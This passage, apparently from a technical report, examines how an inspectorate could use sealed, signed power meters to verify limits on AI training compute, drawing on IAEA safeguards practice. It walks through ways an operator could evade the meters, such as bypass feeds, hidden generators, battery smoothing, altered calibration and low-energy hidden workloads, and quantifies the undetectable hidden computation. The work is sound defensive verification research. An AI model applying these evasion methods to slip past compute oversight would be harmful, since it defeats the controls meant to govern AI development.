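Uncertainty about cooling can easily be larger. According to interface's figures, cooling, networking, storage and power delivery use 35 to 45 percent of the site's power. If the inspectorate has to estimate this remainder at 40 MW and is wrong by 5 percent, the error is 2 MW, which is 2 percent of the site's load and enough to power about 1,333 accelerators. By comparison, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2 percent for a whole material balance at an enrichment plant and 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant.

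The electricity used for cooling also changes with the weather. Computer Weekly's *Data dive*, an analysis of British grid data, reports sharp increases in small data centers' electricity use in July and August 2025 and attributes them to air conditioners working harder in heatwaves. An inspectorate that relied on a fixed allowance for cooling could accuse an honest operator in summer and overlook hidden work in winter.

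Rack meters avoid most of this problem because they do not measure the cooling plant. Suppose 1,000 meters each measure a 60-kilowatt rack with a typical error of 1 percent, or 600 watts. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the typical error in the total is about 19 kilowatts. Computer Weekly puts an eight-GPU H100 server at roughly 10.2 kilowatts, so this error equals the power draw of about 15 H100s. If a shared calibration fault makes every meter read 1 percent low, the error is 600 kilowatts, or about 470 H100s. A large batch of identical meters could well have such a fault, so the inspectorate should test some of them against an independent reference.

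Rack meters also show which racks used the power. A single H100 at full load draws 700 watts. A rack meter would clearly register that draw in a rack the operator had switched off, but a meter at the site feed could not detect it.

### Supplies that bypass the meter

Accurate meters are of little use if electricity can reach the accelerators without passing through them. Large data centers often have more than one utility feed, and many racks have two power inputs so that the servers keep running if one fails. A meter on only one input might register half the load or almost none of it. Many sites also have backup generators, and some generate part of their everyday power with gas turbines or solar panels.

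The metered boundary has to include all of these supplies. Over any period, the energy used inside it is:

energy used = imports + on-site generation − exports − increase in stored energy

Batteries distort the metered import most over short periods. Batteries that could run a 100 MW site for five minutes would hold about 8.3 megawatt-hours. The site uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, so starting the day with full batteries and ending with empty ones would make the metered import about 0.35 percent too low. Over a month, the error would be only about 0.01 percent.

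An unmetered 2 MW generator, a common size for backup, could run about 1,333 accelerators for as long as it had fuel. In a month it would burn several hundred thousand liters of diesel, so inspectors might notice the fuel deliveries. A gas turbine supplied by pipeline would be harder to detect from outside.

Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. They also suggest comparing the meter readings with the site's electrical equipment, cooling and heat output. Almost all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so a building that gives off much more heat than its metered electricity would produce probably has another power source. But heat is hard to measure precisely, and this method would probably miss a single generator.

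The IAEA glossary recommends using seals and surveillance to help ensure that flow measurements are complete. A data center inspectorate could similarly seal unused circuit breakers and place cameras where cables enter the building. This is easiest at the site feed, which has few entry points. Metering 1,000 racks with two inputs each involves 2,000 cables that someone could bypass. Using both site and rack meters reduces this weakness, because power that bypasses a rack meter but still comes through the site feed will appear in the balance as an unexplained load.

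### Batteries and power smoothing

Energy storage can also hide the power fluctuations of training while barely changing total energy use. A battery would discharge while the accelerators compute and recharge while they exchange results, so a meter on the supply side would register a steady load.

If the site's servers draw 60 MW for two-thirds of each second and 42 MW for the remaining third, keeping the supply at its average of 54 MW would require only about 1.1 kilowatt-hours of storage, roughly a fiftieth of an electric car's battery. But the equipment would have to absorb 12 MW during each pause and repeat the cycle 86,400 times a day. Kimpson and colleagues point to wear on the storage, the energy lost in every cycle and the cost of power electronics that can handle the full swing. They did not simulate complete smoothing. In their tests of partial smoothing, removing half of the swing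 barely affected detection, but removing at least 90 percent could cut detection roughly in half.

An operator may have legitimate reasons to install such equipment, since large power swings cause problems for the grid. The inspectorate therefore cannot treat smoothing as evidence of cheating, but it can choose where to place meters based on where the smoothing happens. If a battery serves the whole site or a row of racks, a meter between the battery and the accelerators will measure the load before it is smoothed. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training cycle.

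If the storage is inside the racks, the meters have to be closer to the chips. Even a meter on an accelerator's cable cannot recover the original pattern if the chip smooths its own demand, for example with NVIDIA's setting that keeps power above a chosen floor. An agreement could require operators to declare storage and smoothing settings before the inspectorate chooses where to place its meters.

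### The utility's meter

Most data centers already have a utility meter for billing, which belongs to neither the operator nor the inspectorate. The utility loses money if the meter reads too low, so it has a reason to prevent tampering. It can also send the readings to an inspectorate without using the operator's network. However, a government that wanted to conceal a training run could order the utility to change its records, and an operator that owns a power plant may get much of its electricity without a utility.

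Third-party readings can show how much power data centers draw. Computer Weekly analyzed almost 5.4 million rows of half-hourly data from UK Power Networks, which distributes electricity in London and the surrounding region. The data covered 96 data center sites from the beginning of 2023 to April 2026. Each figure is the power a site imported as a share of the maximum it had booked. The average was just over 20 percent, and only 12 percent for the sites with the highest-voltage connections, so booked capacity is a poor guide to actual use.

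An inspectorate cannot add up these ratios to find how much energy a site used. They fall when a site either draws less power or books more capacity. Computer Weekly thinks new capacity explains a sudden drop at the largest sites in September and October 2023. The inspectorate would need the original energy readings and data on any power generated on site.

Half-hourly readings also cannot show individual training cycles, because each reading covers about 1,800 of them. Computer Weekly nevertheless links spikes from late 2024 to large training runs, and links a jagged rise that began in November 2025 to the first British clusters of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The timing is plausible, but the article infers the type of work from the dates and the shape of the chart. Testing new servers or running a busy inference service could also increase demand.

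The article instead suggests that a large spike in late March 2026 occurred because operators increased their consumption to avoid losing unused grid capacity under new rules. It gives a deadline of March 13, before the spike, so this connection is also uncertain. But the incentive is real, and it could lead an operator to run equipment just to influence a meter reading.

An inspectorate with its own meter on the same feed can use the utility's readings as an inexpensive check. Two meters each accurate to 0.2 percent should agree to within about 0.4 percent, apart from transformer errors and any losses between them. A larger difference would be a reason to inspect both. However, the two meters could agree perfectly even if an unmetered generator were supplying the racks, because neither would measure the generator's output.

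## Sealing, authenticating and maintaining the meter

An inspectorate's meters have to stay for years in a building owned by the party it is monitoring. Security specialists usually consider equipment fairly safe while it is in use, because its owner controls who can reach it. Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, point out that this period may be high-risk for a nuclear inspectorate, which leaves its equipment with the operator.

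### Buying the meter and examining it

Tampering can begin before the meter reaches the site. Few customers buy inspection equipment, so an attacker can infer from an order who will use it. The attacker could then alter a design file, substitute a component or intercept the package at customs. Ordering a standard commercial meter would attract less attention, but Haddal and colleagues warn that commercial products have their own security risks.

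They recommend omitting any feature the instrument does not need, such as Bluetooth or a USB port. Switching the feature off in software is a weaker protection, because someone may be able to switch it back on. The inspectorate can also collect the meters directly from the manufacturer and check the software's hash against one it received by a different route.

Each new IAEA instrument undergoes a vulnerability review by an independent team from a different national support program than the one that developed the design. Haddal and colleagues recommend another review after any modification. The IAEA also typically runs an unattended system at its headquarters for 90 days, about as long as it will run between inspectors' visits. This test exposes early breakdowns and incorrect settings but could miss a hidden function that waits for a trigger, such as a particular location or radio signal.

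The operator will want to examine the meters too, and random selection lets it do so without handling the ones that the inspectorate installs. For a site that needs 80 meters, the inspectorate could deliver 100, let the operator choose 20 at random to dismantle, and install the rest. If five of the 100 contained a hidden radio, the operator would have about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one of them; if only one did, the chance would be 20 percent. The inspectorate should create the meters' secret keys after the selection, so that the dismantled units reveal the design but no working keys. The operator would gain copies to practice tampering with, though the IAEA assumes its opponents can get these anyway.

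### Fitting and calibrating it

The operator's electricians will probably fit the meter, since they are responsible for the circuit's safety. Inspectors need to watch the work and inspect the wiring on both sides of the meter. A seal on the meter cannot show whether the cable still supplies the racks on the drawing, or whether someone has connected a second cable upstream.

Inspectors can follow the cable from the circuit breaker through the meter to the racks, photograph it, and seal the panels and junction boxes along the way. They can also ask the operator to disconnect the backup batteries and open the breaker. If a server behind the meter keeps running, it has another source of power. The inspectorate would have to repeat these checks after any major electrical work, and should make some of them without warning.

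A common type of current transformer produces 5 amperes when the main cable carries 1,000, so the meter's calibration factor is 200. If someone changes the factor to 196, every later reading will be 2 percent low, even if the seal is intact. The joint calibration should compare the meter with a trusted reference instrument at several levels of load. The meter can then include its calibration factor in every signed report, which would expose any later change from the agreed value. The reports would not reveal a gradual change in the sensor, so inspectors also need to return and attach a portable reference meter to the same cable.

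The inspectorate also needs to keep the meter's error secret, because an operator could exploit it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) warns that a long series of readings might reveal an instrument's future errors, so the agency may have to keep the data secret until the next calibration. Secrecy would be harder in a data center, where the operator often has its own accurate meter on the same cable and could estimate the difference between the two meters from a few of the inspectorate's readings.

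### How seals and enclosures work

A passive seal needs no power. The IAEA has used a copper and brass one since the 1960s. An inspector passes a wire through the closure, joins the ends inside the seal and snaps a cap over them. Before the seal is used, the inspectorate photographs the random scratches and smears of solder on the metal inside. After an inspector removes the seal, staff at headquarters compare the marks with the photographs to make sure that nobody has substituted another seal. They also check the wire.

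Some passive seals use a loop of plastic optical fibers instead of a wire. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) explains that when an inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts into the bundle and blocks some fibers at random. Light shining through the loop then produces a unique pattern of bright and dark points, which inspectors can compare on site with a reference image.

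An undamaged passive seal is good evidence that nobody has opened the closure. A broken seal means that someone may have opened it, but does not show when or why, and an accident is plausible in a busy server room. The inspectorate discovers the break only at its next visit.

An active fiber-optic seal repeatedly checks that its fiber loop is intact. The IAEA's Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) sends a pulse of light through a thin glass fiber about eight times a second and records when any interruption occurs and how long it lasts. In 2011, the agency knew of no way to splice the fiber between pulses. The inspectorate can read the seal remotely and compare its log with the operator's repair records. However, the log can show that a cabinet was open for four minutes, but not what anyone did inside.

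Neither kind of seal can detect a hole drilled through the back of the cabinet. That requires a tamper-indicating enclosure, whose walls show damage. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, a Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes several designs. Anodized aluminum has an oxide layer that is difficult to repair invisibly, and brittle ceramic shatters. Optical fibers or conductive layers in a wall stop carrying a signal if someone cuts them. A light sensor can detect an opening in a normally dark box, provided the intruder cannot erase the record afterward.

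A foil of fine wires lines the inside of the EOSS housing, and if a drill breaks the foil, the seal erases its secret keys. An internal battery that lasts about ten years keeps power available for the erasure.

Inspectors who rely on visual checks have to see every surface of an enclosure, which may be impossible if the meter is mounted against a wall behind a rack. Routine maintenance can also scratch the enclosure and create false alarms. Even a perfect enclosure protects only its contents, so it cannot reveal changes to the wiring outside.

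The IAEA is replacing both of its main seals, partly because attackers have more time to study a design the longer it stays in use. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that a new passive seal, which inspectors can verify on site, is gradually replacing the metal one. A new electronic seal has begun to replace the older electronic seal, EOSS, and was in use at eight facilities in four countries.

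### Signed readings and health reports

The meter should sign its readings as close to the sensor as possible. Sandia National Laboratories recommends putting the sensor, its electronics and the circuit that digitizes the signal inside a tamper-indicating enclosure. The computers that collect the signed data can then be ordinary commercial products.

A clamp around a thick cable may not fit in the same box as the electronics. If it doesn't, the wire between them carries an unsigned signal. Nuclear inspectors run such wires through metal conduit and check the conduit by eye, a method that Sandia considered inadequate. Time-domain reflectometry, which sends a pulse along a cable and times the echoes, might help because the echoes change if someone cuts or splices the cable. The IAEA was testing such a system in 2025, though its report does not specify what the system would be used for.

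Each meter should generate its own secret key and never release it, while both sides receive the matching public key. Someone who extracted the key from one meter could not use it to impersonate the others. Every signed message should contain the meter's identity, the time and a sequence number. If message 5,001 arrives after message 4,999, the inspectorate knows that one is missing.

The meter also has to report its own state of health, which can include its temperature, battery level, remaining storage and any signs of tampering. The IAEA encrypts such data when they could reveal a weakness. For example, an operator that learned that the backup battery was dead would know that cutting the main power would stop the instrument.

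In 2011, the agency's computers collected these reports every night, and technicians normally reviewed them daily but could take up to three working days. That schedule would be too slow if every meter at a large data center failed together. If the 67,000 accelerators at the 100-megawatt site in the previous example were H100s running at half their peak 16-bit speed, they could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 8.4 hours. A single 60-kilowatt rack would need about 500 days. An inspectorate could therefore wait for the daily review when one rack meter fails but would need an immediate alarm for simultaneous failures.

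Failures may be uncommon. The IAEA reports that its surveillance, measurement and electronic sealing systems exceeded 99.9 percent availability in the year to June 2025, a figure based on failures as a share of uses. It attributes this to redundant equipment, modular designs and preventive maintenance.

### Repairing and removing it

The agreement should allow the operator to break a seal in an emergency that cannot wait for an inspector, such as a burning smell behind a sealed panel, provided that it reports the event and keeps the pieces. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), the IAEA lets operators in nuclear safeguards either apply seals or remove them, but not both. Under a similar rule, a data center's staff could cut a seal to make a repair, and an inspector would fit the new one. Other monitoring, such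 as a camera or a second meter, would still have to cover the time between the two steps.

Good design can make repairs less intrusive. EOSS keeps its replaceable batteries in an outer compartment, so changing them does not expose the keys and electronics inside. For a more serious fault, inspectors could replace the whole meter and examine the old one elsewhere. If the old meter still works, running both on the same cable for a few days would reveal any difference in their readings. The replacement needs its own keys, calibration and seals. Haddal and colleagues advise against sending equipment back to the vendor, where someone could modify it.

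The inspectorate should also remove some working meters at random and dismantle them in its own laboratory to look for tampering that the seals did not reveal. Before a meter leaves the site, the operator may want proof that it contains no sensitive recordings, so the two sides need to agree on which data the inspectorate may take and how to erase the rest.

An attacker can study a discarded meter to learn how its seals and electronics work, and perhaps whether anyone noticed an earlier attack. Haddal and colleagues recommend erasing the data and keeping custody of the equipment until it is destroyed.

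### How a meter can fail

The main classes of failure leave different evidence.

| Failure | Countermeasures | What the inspectorate would see |
|---|---|---|
| Current routed around the sensor | Wiring inspections, sealed junction boxes, another meter upstream | Valid but low readings, and an unexplained load upstream |
| Disturbed sensor | Shielding, a second type of sensor, detectors for heat and magnetic fields | Unusual noise, or disagreement between the sensors |
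| Altered calibration | Signed calibration factors, repeated reference tests | A changed factor, or a steady percentage difference from the reference meter |
| Compromised supply or keys | Independent reviews, random dismantling, a separate key for each meter | Possibly nothing in the meter's own data, or two different messages with the same sequence number |
| Replayed data | Nonces, sequence numbers, a protected clock | Valid signatures on messages with old times or repeated numbers |
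| Convenient outage | Backup power, local storage, a second meter | A gap, perhaps during a repair or a period of heavy use |

Rerouted current and compromised keys are the hardest to detect, because every message can have a valid signature. If current bypasses the sensor, the meter may be working perfectly and signing an accurate measurement of the wrong load. Better cryptography cannot correct this, so the inspectorate needs evidence from outside the instrument, ideally from another manufacturer's meter at a different point in the power path. Even a second meter would miss a feed that bypassed both.

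Many outages are harmless if the meter stores its readings. At ten readings a second and four bytes per reading, a year's data would take about 1.3 gigabytes, which fits easily on a memory card. Cutting the network cable would then only delay the data, but the inspectorate would permanently lose information if the meter stopped measuring.

Nuclear seals help inspectors recover from a loss of access. In June 2026, when the IAEA hoped to resume inspections in Iran, its head said the first goal would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any of that material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). An intact seal on a broken power meter would not help inspectors recover in this way, because nobody can later measure the electricity the meter missed.

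An agreement could treat any period of missing meter data as one of full use, unless a second meter shows otherwise. The operator would then gain little from an outage. This rule would be reasonable for one rack, but if all of an honest operator's meters failed overnight, the operator could appear to have reached the treaty limit. Large sites would therefore need backup meters before accepting the rule. The inspectorate should also look for patterns in the gaps. Accidental failures may cluster around repairs, but repeated gaps just before unexplained changes in load would justify an inspection.

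### What the operator risks

A fast probe could record much more than whether a chip is training. The layers of a model take different amounts of time and power, so the sequence of fluctuations in power might reveal how many layers it has and how large they are. During decode, a chip runs through the model repeatedly to generate an answer, and counting the repetitions could reveal the answer's length. Because the values in a calculation affect its energy use, a sensitive enough recording might leak information about the model's parameters or a user's text, although this would be much harder on a chip that serves many people at once.

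Nuclear agreements address similar fears partly through legal duties. The Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA broader inspection powers, requires the agency to protect "commercial, technological and industrial secrets". The IAEA's policy on remote monitoring also gave states the right to know what kind of information its equipment transmits. An AI company might want more than legal protection, since someone who stole a recording could keep analyzing it for years.

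The simplest protection is to limit the meter's bandwidth. An electronic filter between the sensor and the digitizer can remove fast fluctuations, so a later software change cannot recover them. The operator can test the filter by feeding it known signals. Ten readings a second from a rack or site meter would still be enough to look for the one-second cycle of a large training run, but the filter would make Kimpson's method impossible, since that method relies on much faster fluctuations.

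If the inspectorate needs a fast probe, it can analyze the recording on site and send out only the result. At two bytes a sample, Kimpson's probe would produce about 35 gigabytes a day. If the analysis computer instead reported "consistent", "inconsistent" or "no result" every five minutes, its 288 daily reports would need two bits each, or 72 bytes a day. But the inspectorate cannot recheck a result without the recording. One compromise is to store recent recordings on site in a cabinet sealed by both sides, which they would open together only if there were a dispute.

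An agreement on what the meter may send is useful only if the operator can check what it does send. Encryption makes this difficult because the operator cannot read what leaves its building. The operator could keep a copy of every encrypted message and receive the decryption key after submitting its declaration for the period the messages cover. It could then confirm that the meter had sent only the agreed fields.

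A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, so a malicious device that had obtained one could leak it in an output of just 72 bytes a day. The format and timing of messages should therefore be fixed. Some signature methods also include a random number in which a device could hide information, so the parties should choose a method that allows only one valid signature for each message.

The operator also has reason to fear that a foreign device could contain a microphone, provide a route into the company's network, or fail and shut down a rack. A clamp-on sensor reduces the risk of a shutdown. A one-way data link protects the network, but it also stops the inspectorate from sending nonces, so the inspectorate would have to use the meter's clock and sequence numbers to detect replayed data.

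Remote software updates create a similar conflict. An operator might reasonably object that an update could add a new function to a meter the day after it passed its examination. Requiring both sides to review each update would reduce that risk but delay security fixes. After a major update, each side could again choose some units at random to examine.

### The scale of IAEA practice

An older IAEA article lists the agency's equipment as more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 installed seals. The camera figure is still about right. The IAEA's summary for 2023 gives 1,376 cameras, and Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 1,400 in 2025. The same two sources give 26,000 seals for 2023 and more than 24,000 for 2025, but these are seals that inspectors verified during the year,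 not the number installed at one time. Xinhua gives no new figure for sensors, so the 400 may be out of date.

In June 2025, the IAEA's full safeguards register listed about 55,600 active items, including computers and laboratory equipment. They had cost more than €259 million, and the agency was using them at its headquarters and in 59 countries.

Metering every rack at one 100-megawatt data center would take 500 to 2,000 instruments, more than the 400 sensors in the older IAEA article. Servicing them could also be more work, because data center staff replace parts frequently, while some nuclear containers stay closed for years. Metering whole rows of racks would require far fewer instruments. In rooms that people rarely enter, the inspectorate might avoid sealing each cabinet. The IAEA already uses laser curtains at five facilities to detect anyone entering a storage area, and a similar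 system could guard a room of electrical switches.

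## How much computation a power reading can rule out

Even if every seal is intact and the meter measures an accelerator's power without error, the inspectorate learns only how much energy the chip used, while the agreement limits the number of operations. To convert energy into operations, the inspectorate needs to know the energy used per operation, which the operator can change.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed using power meters to help inspectors estimate a data center's total computation. Kimpson and colleagues, including Baker and Graham, later studied how well this would work against an operator that is trying to cheat. In their paper on covert compute, they calculate that a perfect meter could fail to rule out hidden computation of up to 1.16 times the declared-format capacity of one A100. This capacity is the number of operations the chip could execute by running the whole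 time at its published peak speed in the number format the operator declared. Hidden computation can exceed this capacity because it may use a faster format. In an actual test, the researchers hid 0.41 times this capacity.

### One reading, many workloads

The paper describes a chip's power with a simple equation:

P = rF + P₀

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy per operation. P₀ is the overhead, the power used for anything other than computation, such as idle circuits and cooling.

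If a chip draws 200 watts and its overhead is 80 watts, the other 120 watts could power 120 trillion operations a second at 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each, or 60 trillion at 2 picojoules. The meter reads 200 watts in both cases. The inspectorate also cannot assume that the overhead is always 80 watts, because the operator can change it.

The energy per operation has its own equation:

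r = α × (C ÷ N) × V²

A chip computes by switching transistors, which charges and discharges small capacitances in its circuits. The switching energy per operation is proportional to αCV²/N, where C is the total capacitance of the logic, α is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and N is the number of operations the chip completes per cycle. Clock speed is not in the formula because, at a fixed voltage, doubling it doubles both the operations per second and the power they need. However, a faster clock usually requires a higher voltage, which raises the energy per operation.

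### What changes the energy per operation

Number format has by far the largest effect on energy per operation, because wider numbers need more circuitry. *From Picojoules to Gigawatt-Hours* (Fröning, Barley and Gausepohl, 2026) lists typical energy use for chips made with the same 7-nanometer technology as the A100. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 1.31 picojoules, two 16-bit ones 0.34 and two 8-bit integers 0.07. On a real A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the format using the most energy per operation used 13.5 times as much as the one using the least.

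The same calculation can also use different amounts of energy on different data. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) attributes this to bits in the arithmetic circuits flipping between 0 and 1 as new values arrive. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) summarizes the evidence. When an A100 multiplied matrices of random values, it drew 67 percent more power and ran 4 percent slower than with fixed values, so each operation took about 74 percent more energy. Kimpson and colleagues tried six kinds of data, from all zeros to a checkerboard that flips every bit, and found that consumption typically varied by a factor of 1.88. Consumption was about as high for ordinary random numbers as for the checkerboard.

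Fetching data from memory can take much more energy than the arithmetic. In Fröning and colleagues' figures, reading 64 bits takes 7.5 picojoules from a small memory on the chip and 250 to 450 picojoules from the high-bandwidth memory beside it. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests, however, moving the data to the more distant memory raised the energy per operation by only 4 percent. Large matrix multiplications use each number many times, so the energy of fetching it is spread over many operations. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect in work that reuses data less.

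Voltage is the factor they could not measure, because the computing platform did not let them set the clock. They assume that the operator can move the voltage by about 10 percent in either direction, which would change the energy per operation by a factor of up to (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5. Fröning and colleagues did control the clock, on a smaller chip called the A30. The energy for a given task was lowest at intermediate clock speeds, because the chip draws constant power for longer when the clock is slow and needs more voltage when it is fast. Raising the clock from 945 to 1,440 megahertz increased the energy per operation from 6.15 to 10.32 picojoules for a layer of a very small language model, but only from 1.47 to 1.60 for a layer of a very large one.

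The three factors that Kimpson and colleagues measured multiply to about 26, close to the 25-fold range in their tests. That range ran from 0.786 picojoules for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers with rapidly changing bits.

### Deriving the bound

The calculation assumes that the declared work ran in the declared format, so even the figure of 1.16 depends on another check. The inspectorate raises an alarm only if the energy total exceeds what honest work could use, because hidden work can only increase it.

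An honest operator might have processed expensive data on a chip with high overhead, so the inspectorate has to accept any total up to that level. A dishonest operator can run the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep the overhead low and spend the savings on hidden work. In symbols:

hidden operations ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) × declared operations + overhead energy saved] ÷ r_cov

Dividing everything by the chip's declared-format capacity turns the right-hand side into sh + b, where

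s = (r_hi − r_lo) ÷ r_cov

b = ΔP₀ ÷ (r_cov × peak rate)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| h | Declared operations as a share of declared-format capacity | Between 0 and 1 |
| r_hi | Highest energy per declared operation | 2.19 picojoules |
| r_lo | Lowest energy per declared operation | 1.10 picojoules |
| r_cov | Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| ΔP₀ | Highest possible overhead minus the lowest | 41.2 watts |
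| Peak rate | Published top speed in the declared format, here 16-bit | 312 trillion operations a second |
| γ | Peak rate in the hidden format divided by peak rate in the declared one | 2, for hidden 8-bit integers |
| s | Extra hidden work that each unit of declared work can conceal | About 2.14 |
| b | Hidden work that savings in overhead can conceal | About 0.26 |

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. In that time, the chip can execute at most (1 − h)γ times its declared-format capacity. The hidden work has to fit within both limits, so the bound is the smaller of the two:

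β(h) = min[sh + b, (1 − h)γ]

The energy limit rises with the amount of declared work, because declared work can hide undeclared work, while the time limit falls. The worst case for the inspectorate is where the two limits are equal, at h = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ).

Measuring for longer does not lower β. Over a month, both the chip's capacity and the energy the operator can save are 30 times as large as over a day, so the ratio stays the same. Measuring more often does not help either if the operator can vary the energy per operation and the overhead freely from moment to moment. Kimpson and colleagues expect that real chips are less flexible and that a detailed power trace could therefore narrow the range somewhat.

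### The worst case on an A100

With the values in the table, s is (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or about 2.14. A hidden workload running at 312 trillion operations per second and using 0.51 picojoules per operation would draw about 159 watts, so b is 41.2 ÷ 159, or about 0.26. The two limits both equal 1.16 when the declared work uses 42 percent of capacity.

Over ten seconds, the chip can perform at most 3.12 × 10^15 operations in the declared format, and the operator declares 1.31 × 10^15. Under the model, the chip could reach the same energy total in two ways.

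| | Honest run at its most expensive | Cheating run at its cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work | 2,870 joules | 1,440 joules |
| Overhead | 1,010 joules | 600 joules |
| Hidden work | None | 1,840 joules |
| Total | 3,880 joules | 3,880 joules |

With 1,840 joules, the operator could run 3.6 × 10^15 hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each, nearly three times as many as it declared. Both totals are somewhat high because the declared-work figures include some baseline power that the overhead row counts again, but the excess cancels out when one total is subtracted from the other.

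An operator could get near the worst case with an ordinary workload. If a chip runs its declared work at half its peak speed, as in many of the earlier examples, the bound is 1.0. The bound falls to 0.2 when the declared work uses 90 percent of capacity, and to zero at 100 percent because no chip time is left. An idle chip still has a bound of 0.26, all from uncertainty about the overhead.

The energy range for declared work comes from 16-bit matrix multiplications with different data and memory use. The low end, 1.10 picojoules, is close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. A developer could not run a useful model on zeros alone, but a power meter does not show which data the chip processed.

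To estimate the overhead, the researchers took 25 power readings of an A100 that was not computing. The readings ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold card to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. The researchers then widened this range by 5 percent at each end to allow for error in the chip's energy counter, which made it 41.2 watts wide.

The researchers measured the energy used per hidden operation in a series of ten-second tests. In each test, the chip ran the same declared job for about three seconds, then performed a varying number of hidden multiplications, and idled for the rest. Total energy rose linearly with the number of hidden operations. For 8-bit zeros, the slope was 0.53 picojoules per operation, and the researchers used its lower confidence limit of 0.51. Dividing the total energy of the hidden work by its number of operations would have given a figure 0.26 picojoules higher, because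 it would have included energy that the chip uses even when idle.

The worst case falls to 0.66 if the hidden work also has to use a 16-bit format, and to 0.91 if it can use 8-bit integers but both formats run only at the speeds the researchers achieved.

### Hiding work in a real test

The bound of 1.16 assumes the operator can reach every favorable extreme at once. Kimpson and colleagues don't show that any real workload can do this, so they also looked for the most computation they could hide in practice.

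Each test compared two ten-second runs on another A100. The honest run performed a 16-bit job on data that takes more energy to process, then idled. The cheating run performed the same number of declared operations on data that takes less energy to process, and added enough hidden 8-bit work to use about the same total energy. A cheating run passed if its energy use stayed below the average for honest runs plus three standard deviations.

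The accepted hidden work rose from 0.19 times capacity when the declared work used 10 percent of the chip to 0.41 times capacity when it used 21.6 percent. In the second case, the cheating run with the highest power reading was below the alarm threshold by only 0.86 percent of the honest average. The theoretical bound at that level of declared work is 0.72 times capacity, so the accepted hidden work was a little more than half of the bound.

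Time was one reason for the difference. At the speeds the software achieved, the two jobs fitted into ten seconds only if the declared work was no more than about 24 percent of capacity, so the software could not reach the theoretical worst case, at 42 percent. Better software might get closer to it.

The most computation this chip could hide from this kind of check is between 0.41 and 1.16 times its capacity. Even at the lower figure, a thousand A100s would execute 10^24 hidden operations, the draft treaty's limit for a training run, in about 90 days. However, each hidden operation in the test used about 0.54 picojoules, close to the energy used to multiply zeros. The test therefore shows that a meter can miss many operations, but not that those operations could have trained a model.

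### Checks that lower the bound

The inspectorate can lower the bound by learning more about the declared work, the hidden work or the overhead. Each row below also assumes the conditions of the rows above it. The last column shows how long a thousand A100s would take to execute 10^24 hidden operations if each ran as much hidden work as the bound allows.

| Added check or assumption | Condition | Bound | Time to 10^24 |
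|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the number format | The declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 | 32 days |
| Re-execute the declared work | The inspectorate knows the original clock speed, and its own chips use nearly the same energy per operation | 0.34 | 109 days |
| Assume a minimum cost for hidden work | Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 | About 520 days |
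| Narrow the overhead range | The chip was busy throughout, with its data in memory | 0.059 | About 630 days |

Re-executing the declared work shows how much energy it should have used. If the operator declared ordinary data but an honest run would have used little energy, the inspectorate no longer has to allow for a high-energy run. The range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules then shrinks to the difference between the two sides' hardware. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules, based on four A100s whose results agreed within 2 to 3 percent, but they did not compare different chip models or cooling systems. With the 0.2 picojoules they use to represent chips from different manufacturers, the bound would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

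The next step has the largest effect but depends on the most debatable condition. Multiplying zeros uses little energy but produces nothing of value, so the researchers measured more realistic work. They ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on real text, with most of its arithmetic converted to 8-bit integers. In the more energy-efficient of two configurations, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times the earlier minimum. At that rate, the energy available in the hiding test would have been enough for only about 0.09 times the chip's capacity.

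The researchers don't claim that all useful computation uses this much power. An operator might find a method that uses less, and the 8-bit layer the researchers tested resembles inference more than training. To rely on the figure of 0.071, an inspectorate would need evidence about how little power a practical training method can use on the chips it monitors.

A verifier could instead assume that hidden training uses a 16-bit format, as much large-scale training has done. Together with re-execution, this assumption gives a bound of 0.23. Kimpson and colleagues consider it reasonable because training a frontier model from scratch with 8-bit integers is impractical. But developers have already trained large models partly in 8-bit *floating-point* formats, which newer chips support and the A100 does not, so the assumption may not hold for later hardware.

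The final step excludes overhead readings from a cold, unused card, since a chip that works throughout the period cannot be in that state. This narrows the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Overhead still accounts for about 70 percent of the bound. If the inspectorate could measure overhead directly through a trusted channel, the bound would fall to 0.030.

### Why re-execution needs the clock speed

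Suppose the inspectorate reruns a declared job at full speed and measures 2.19 picojoules per operation. The operator might have used only 1.46, a third less, by running the same job at a lower clock speed and voltage. The inspectorate would accept the higher total, so the operator could use the other 0.73 picojoules per declared operation for hidden work. Putting this difference into the formula gives a bound of about 0.98, not much lower than the 1.16 the inspectorate had before the rerun.

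Kimpson and colleagues also conclude that re-execution without the clock speed leaves the bound near 1. The inspectorate would have the right program and data but would not know the chip's voltage during the original run.

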